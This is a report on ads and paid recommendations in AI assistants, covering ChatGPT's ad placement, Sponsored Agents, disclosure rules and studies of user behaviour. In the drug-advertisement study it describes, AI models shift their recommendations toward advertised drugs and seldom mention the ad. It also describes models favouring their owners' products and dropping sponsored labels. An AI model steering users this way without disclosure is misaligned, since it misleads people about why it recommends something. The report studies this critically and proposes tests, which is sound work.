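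In a later article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, Tang and Shin (2026) report that many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. The original study gives little evidence that the advertisements were responsible. The 21 people it counted as planning to act on the chatbot's suggestions came from all the groups, including those without advertisements, and mostly talked about diet, exercise and health.

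Zelch, Hagen and Potthast (2024), in *A User Study on the Acceptance of Native Advertising in Generative IR*, tested native advertisements, which are made to look like the content around them. They had AI models insert brand names into answers to questions such as "What to watch?", then asked people to judge the quality of the text. Before the researchers revealed the advertising, 60 of the 175 participants mentioned it. Learning about it hardly changed the ratings. For general questions answered by GPT-4, the average informativeness score fell from 5.0 to 4.9 out of 6.

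The advertisements people spotted were mostly the ones that didn't fit. One reader thought a closing mention of Samsung was "strange and out of context", and several complained about an answer on dinner parties that named about ten brands. A traveller who asks for a hotel expects to hear the name of one, so a single recommendation doesn't stand out in this way. People may therefore notice steering in "Try the Bellevue" less often than they noticed the advertisements in these two studies.

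Newer methods could make advertisements harder to spot and label. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts the probability of each next piece of text as the model writes, so that sponsored content becomes a natural part of the answer. The answer may then have no separate sentence to label as an advertisement.

*Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which a company pays to have its running shoes included in the material an AI uses to write its answer. A label for this would be hard to word, because the company has paid for the AI to consider its shoes but not necessarily to recommend them.

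### What would a spoken label have to do?

No experiment appears to have tested a spoken sponsorship label on an assistant's single recommendation. The nearest evidence comes from podcasts, where hosts often read the advertisements themselves. The Advertising Standards Authority, the UK's advertising regulator, notes in *Disclosure of host read ads in podcasts* that advertisers need to take extra steps when an advertisement closely resembles the material around it. An assistant has the same problem, since it normally uses one voice for everything.

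ASA's *New guidance on making ads clear in podcasts* describes consumer research in which listeners valued a clear label at the start of an advertisement, and "paid-for advertisement" was among the terms they recognised best. This suggests that an assistant should say "This is a paid-for advertisement" before it names the Bellevue, because a listener who hears the label last may already have accepted the recommendation. But the podcast listeners only reported what they found helpful, which doesn't show that a label at the start would change what they buy.

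An assistant could also use sound to mark a paid answer. *Conversational Information Seeking* describes research on changing the voice where text would use bold type. A second voice for advertisements might be easy to notice, but listeners would first have to learn what it meant.

People would also have to remember the label. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a banner stayed on the screen throughout the conversation, but a spoken label lasts only a second or two. Munz and Morwitz found that listeners have more trouble than readers keeping product details in mind. A traveller who hears the recommendation at breakfast and books in the evening may remember the Bellevue but forget that it paid to be recommended.

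The hardest problem is what the assistant leaves out, because a traveller who hears "Sponsored" learns nothing about the Station Hotel. The assistant would have to say something like "The Bellevue paid for this recommendation. Otherwise I would have suggested the Station Hotel," and few companies would want to pay for a recommendation that came with that disclosure.

Researchers could test these versions by giving four groups the same spoken recommendation with no label, a label before it, a label after it, or a label that also names the hotel the assistant would otherwise have chosen. If half of the people accepted the unlabelled recommendation, as with the batteries, they would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. Asking people the next day whether the hotel had paid would show whether they still remembered the label.

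### What do the rules require?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain that it requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This kind of disclosure made no difference in their experiment, but it could matter more on a telephone call, where people might mistake a realistic voice for a person's. A separate law, EU Regulation 2024/900, requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsors, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that it doesn't govern chatbots.

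The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive deals with paid recommendations more directly by banning companies from hiding payments for a higher place in search results. It defines ranking as the relative prominence of products, whatever technology presents them, so the ban would probably cover a hotel that pays to be the only one an assistant names.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices in general. The commission's endorsement guides add that when a spoken claim needs a disclosure, the disclosure should be audible too, so a label on the assistant's phone app would probably not be enough for a recommendation that people only hear. But neither the American nor the European rules require the assistant to name the hotel it would have recommended without the payment.

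## Do today's assistants give biased or paid recommendations, and do users follow them?

ChatGPT has carried ads since February 2026, but OpenAI places them below the answer and says they don't influence it. Experiments show that an ad can change a model's recommendation if the ad is in the model's input, but they don't prove that any company allows this. Field data show that people look up products that chatbots name, but the data don't cover voice assistants or purchases.

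### How many options do people get?

According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT can show several products with pictures, details and links when a question suggests that someone wants to buy something. OpenAI also describes side-by-side comparisons of products' prices, reviews and features. This is more like a short results page than a single spoken recommendation.

According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, the current voice mode shows replies as text while the assistant speaks, and the assistant can add visual results. The text repeats the spoken reply, but the visual results could include hotels that the assistant doesn't mention aloud.

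ChatGPT's voice mode also works in a car, through Apple CarPlay, and on a locked phone. Someone who isn't looking at a screen has only the spoken reply, so a reply that names one hotel would be a true single recommendation. The traveller can check the name later in the chat history. If a connected app needs approval to do something, the user has to give it on the screen because ChatGPT doesn't accept spoken approval, whereas the battery shoppers only had to say "yes" to Alexa.

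Alexa is the clearest example of an assistant that offers one product at a time, as it did in the Indian store test and the battery experiment. But those experiments can't show how Alexa answers in late 2026.

In January 2026, Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini app, Fortune (2026) reported. But according to Seer Interactive's *What Marketers Should Know About AI in the Ecommerce & Advertising Landscape* (2026), brands can put offers into the shopping comparisons in AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. These comparisons still show rival products.

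### Where does ChatGPT put paid content?

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its $8-a-month Go plan. By August it had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The company hopes to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, as Axios reported in *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

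Ads in ChatGPT are labelled and appear below the answer. OpenAI lists the parts of an ad as the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a description, a picture and a link. Someone who only listens would miss all of these, and the help page for voice mode doesn't mention advertising. In October, OpenAI announced a newer, more visual format in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). It includes several pictures, which can appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

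OpenAI states in *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" its answers. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ads. OpenAI also bans political advertising and keeps other ads away from conversations about politics or personal health. Under these rules, a candidate can't pay to appear in ChatGPT's answers or in ads beside them.

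OpenAI also ranks the ads themselves, but users don't see the ranking. If several advertisers qualify, OpenAI considers each ad's relevance and each advertiser's bid, then shows one ad unit. If the Bellevue and the Station Hotel both competed for the space, the traveller would see only the winner. Still, the ad is labelled and separate from the answer, so it is more like a sponsored link than a biased answer.

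In March, OpenAI reported that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, but it gave no figures. Few dismissals could mean that people don't mind the ads or that they don't notice them. In Tang and colleagues' chatbot experiment, about half of the people shown a "Sponsored" link did not notice it.

### Are Sponsored Agents different?

In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, on 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which are advertiser-sponsored AI agents that a person can chat with after clicking on an ad. Choi (2026) reports in the Korean news outlet iNews24 that the test involves some US advertisers and that people can ask the agent about a product's features and uses. OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chats.

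This is the closest thing in ChatGPT to the chatbots that actively persuaded people in the book experiment. Labels did little to reduce those chatbots' influence, so a label may not do much here either. But the book shoppers had asked a general shopping assistant for help, whereas someone who clicks on the Bellevue's ad has chosen to talk to the Bellevue and would expect it to praise its own rooms.

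The separation also makes it easier to get a second opinion. A traveller can go back to ChatGPT and ask whether the Station Hotel is better. We don't know how many people would do this, and a persuasive agent might convince them that they don't need to.

### Can an ad change the model's answer?

The strongest evidence that ads can influence a model comes from Omar and colleagues' study of drug recommendations, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. They gave 33 medical cases written by physicians to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In some tests, a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement came immediately before the case, while the patient's details and the possible treatments stayed the same.

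*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that models chose a drug in 35% of responses without an ad for it and in 47.6% with the ad. The ad changed the recommendation in a net of about one in eight responses.

The size of the effect varied a lot between models. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (Jeannot, 2026), a physician's summary of the paper, reports increases of more than 20 percentage points for the three Gemini models and between 3 and 18 points for OpenAI's models. The three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. In four combinations of model and case, the model went from never choosing the advertised drug to choosing it every time. These were the versions available in February 2026, so newer ones might respond differently.

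The ads mostly changed which of several reasonable drugs a model recommended. They did not clearly make the models recommend unsuitable drugs or supplements that lack evidence. This protects patients from the worst advice but makes the influence hard to detect, because a doctor who checks the answer will find nothing wrong with it. Similarly, if the Bellevue and the Station Hotel were both good, the traveller would have no reason to suspect an ad when the assistant recommended the Bellevue.

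When the models explained their choices in their own words, only 29.9% of responses mentioned the ad. When they chose the advertised drug, their responses repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% otherwise. A user could therefore hear the advertiser's arguments without learning that they came from an ad.

The two accounts disagree about funding. Shryock mentions support from US public research grants, while Jeannot reports no funding and no declared conflicts of interest. Neither mentions money from a drug or AI company.

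The drug experiment doesn't show that ads affect ChatGPT's ordinary answers, because the researchers put the ad into the model's input and OpenAI says it keeps ads out. The exception is when a user chooses "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which shares the ad with the model. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence the reply, but the experiment gives a reason to test whether the ad's text does. The experiment also didn't measure what patients or doctors did with the recommendations.

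Users may be able to undo this sort of influence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations, using 12 models. An instruction from the user of about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect in every model. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that still needs attention from policymakers.

Asking for a table brings back the alternatives that a single recommendation leaves out, but this only helps people who have a screen and think to ask.

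### What happened to the ranking?

An assistant that searches the web before answering, as ChatGPT's voice mode can, may start from a ranked list, even if the user never sees it. OpenAI says that for shopping research, ChatGPT reads public retail sites directly. It describes the results as "organic", meaning unpaid, though unpaid results can still favour one side.

An assistant that reads only the first five results won't consider a hotel ranked seventh, even if that hotel is the best in town.

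The traveller can't scroll down to correct for a bad order, as some students in the eye-tracking experiments did. An assistant could do this for them, since software can read 50 results as easily as five, but it may not treat those results equally. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) cites research on position bias in language models that rank items. If a model favours whatever it reads first, a high rank could both get the Bellevue onto the list and make the model prefer it.

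After an assistant recommends a product, it can also rank the shops that sell it. When a user clicked on a product in ChatGPT's early shopping feature, they might see a list of shops. The Keyword reported in 2025 that outside data providers mostly determined the order of that list. OpenAI may have changed this since, but a company could pass on someone else's ranking in this way without changing its assistant's answers.

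Companies can also try to influence the pages that assistants read. Researchers at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers (*New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice*, 2026). A clinic can get this result without paying an AI company, by publishing material that the chatbot finds and repeats.

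Some of that material may be advertising. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the IPA, a British trade body for advertising agencies, describes articles that *TIME* magazine has created for AI systems to read, including information that brands can pay to add. The IPA warns that an assistant may drop an article's "sponsored" label when it turns the article into a recommendation. Perplexity, an AI search company, has reportedly blocked the sponsored material. Advertising in these articles could get around a rule like OpenAI's, because the advertiser pays the publisher rather than the assistant's owner.

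### Is there evidence that companies steer people for money?

Models can favour a product without anyone paying for it. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models preferred familiar drug brands to alternatives with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, their choices would have made medicines substantially more expensive. The researchers linked the preference to how well known and visible the brands were online. Past marketing may have contributed to that visibility, but this is different from an AI company selling a recommendation.

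A model's recommendations may also favour its owner's products. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review of research on commercial influence, cites a study in which models ranked their owners' AI products about 0.2 places higher than the products' benchmark scores justified. That would hardly matter on a list of ten, but an assistant that names only one product leaves out the runner-up, so even a small bias could determine which of two nearly tied products the user hears about.

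The same review found only two studies of consumer health information that looked at commercial structure or repeated selection of brands. Neither showed systematic commercial steering, but two studies are too few to rule it out.

OpenAI has a financial motive to bring ads closer to its answers. One of its executives said in June that about 20% of users' questions had direct commercial intent, according to AdExchanger. But OpenAI also has a reason to keep ads and answers apart, because advertisers would reach few people if users stopped trusting ChatGPT and left.

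An outside group could test OpenAI's promise by asking ChatGPT the same hotel questions before, during and after an advertising campaign. If the Bellevue appeared in more answers only while it was paying, that would be evidence of steering. The test would have to include similar hotels that weren't advertising, since a news story or a change to the model could also make the Bellevue appear more often. Repeating the test with many advertisers would make coincidence less likely.

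### Do people follow the recommendations?

According to Iannelli and Ai's summary, Kaiser and Schulze studied visits from ChatGPT to 973 online shops and found that the channel was growing but still small. The study counted only people who clicked a link in ChatGPT, so someone who reads about a watch there and then searches for it on Google would look like an ordinary Google visitor.

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *Straight to the Product*, linked chatbot conversations to the same users' later browsing at 20 large retailers. They focused on answers in which the chatbot was the first to mention the store and the user hadn't visited it in the past week. When such an answer named a specific product, 2.07% of users visited that product's page at the store within a day, compared with 0.02% for the same people in earlier weeks.

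That is about a hundredfold increase, but 98 of every 100 answers still led to no such visit. Some people may have bought the product elsewhere or waited longer than a day, and others may only have been curious. The rate is far below the share of battery shoppers who accepted Alexa's first offer, but those shoppers had already agreed to buy batteries, so the two figures measure different things.

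Iannelli and Ai also report that on days when these users opened any product page at the store, 44% viewed a product from their own answer. When they compared the pages with an answer that someone else had received to a similar request, only 1.5% matched. Only 4.7% of answers led to any product page at the store, and 44% of that is the same 2.07%, so the 44% doesn't mean that nearly half of users followed the chatbot's advice.

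Most people didn't use the chatbot's link. Of the visits beyond each person's usual number, 81% showed no sign of the link, so a study that tracked only links would miss them. Many people searched for the product by name instead. The search engine's ranking then has much less influence on the choice, because the shopper already knows which product to look for.

However, the recommendation didn't stop people from comparing products. They viewed two or more in 31.4% of these visits, compared with 26.2% of their other visits. The chatbot seems to have influenced what they looked at first, much as a high rank brought hotels on Expedia more clicks. The data can't show whether it also influenced what they bought.

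### Does being recommended matter more than being mentioned?

In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai studied brands instead of individual products. They focused on people who had shown no recent interest in a brand online, and compared their behavior in the week after a chatbot mentioned it with their behavior in earlier weeks.

| What people did within a week | Earlier weeks | After a recommendation | Rise after a recommendation, in points | Rise after a neutral mention, in points |
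|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Visited a retailer's page for the brand | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Recommendations may have a larger effect than passing mentions because the assistant's endorsement matters, or because people who receive a recommendation have often asked for one and are readier to buy. Iannelli and Ai partly address the second explanation by checking searches for rival brands that the same answer didn't name. Those searches rose by only 0.6 points, compared with 4.4 for the recommended brand, so general interest in the category can't explain most of the difference.

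The order of brands within a chatbot's answer had no reliable effect on what people did later. If position mattered as much there as it does on a search page, the first brand should have had an advantage. In the product study, naming one product instead of several also made no detectable difference to visits. But nobody randomised the answers, and chatbots may name one product for simple requests and several for difficult ones, which could hide a difference.

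Iannelli and Ai both work at Scrunch AI, which uses the same kind of data for reports on how AI affects shopping. The company benefits if brands believe that chatbot recommendations matter. They withhold the size of their panel as commercially sensitive, which makes the results harder to judge. However, they do publish margins of error, and they repeated the main product analysis for a separate five-month period.

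The biggest weakness is that people may have had a product in mind before they asked. Suppose a friend praises the Bellevue to a traveller, who then asks a chatbot for a hotel near the station. If the chatbot names the Bellevue and the traveller looks it up, browsing records would suggest that the chatbot prompted the search, even if the friend had done most of the persuading. Iannelli and Ai found that users had named only 8% of the matched products earlier in the conversation, but they can't see what users were thinking or had heard from friends.

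*From Prompt to Purchase* proposes randomising which of several suitable products an assistant names and measuring the visits that follow. Adding order data from the stores would show whether people bought the product. The same test could compare speech with text, since the paper covers only text chats. The test would need a different outcome measure for AI agents that buy things on a person's behalf, because the shopper may never open the store's website or see a rival product.
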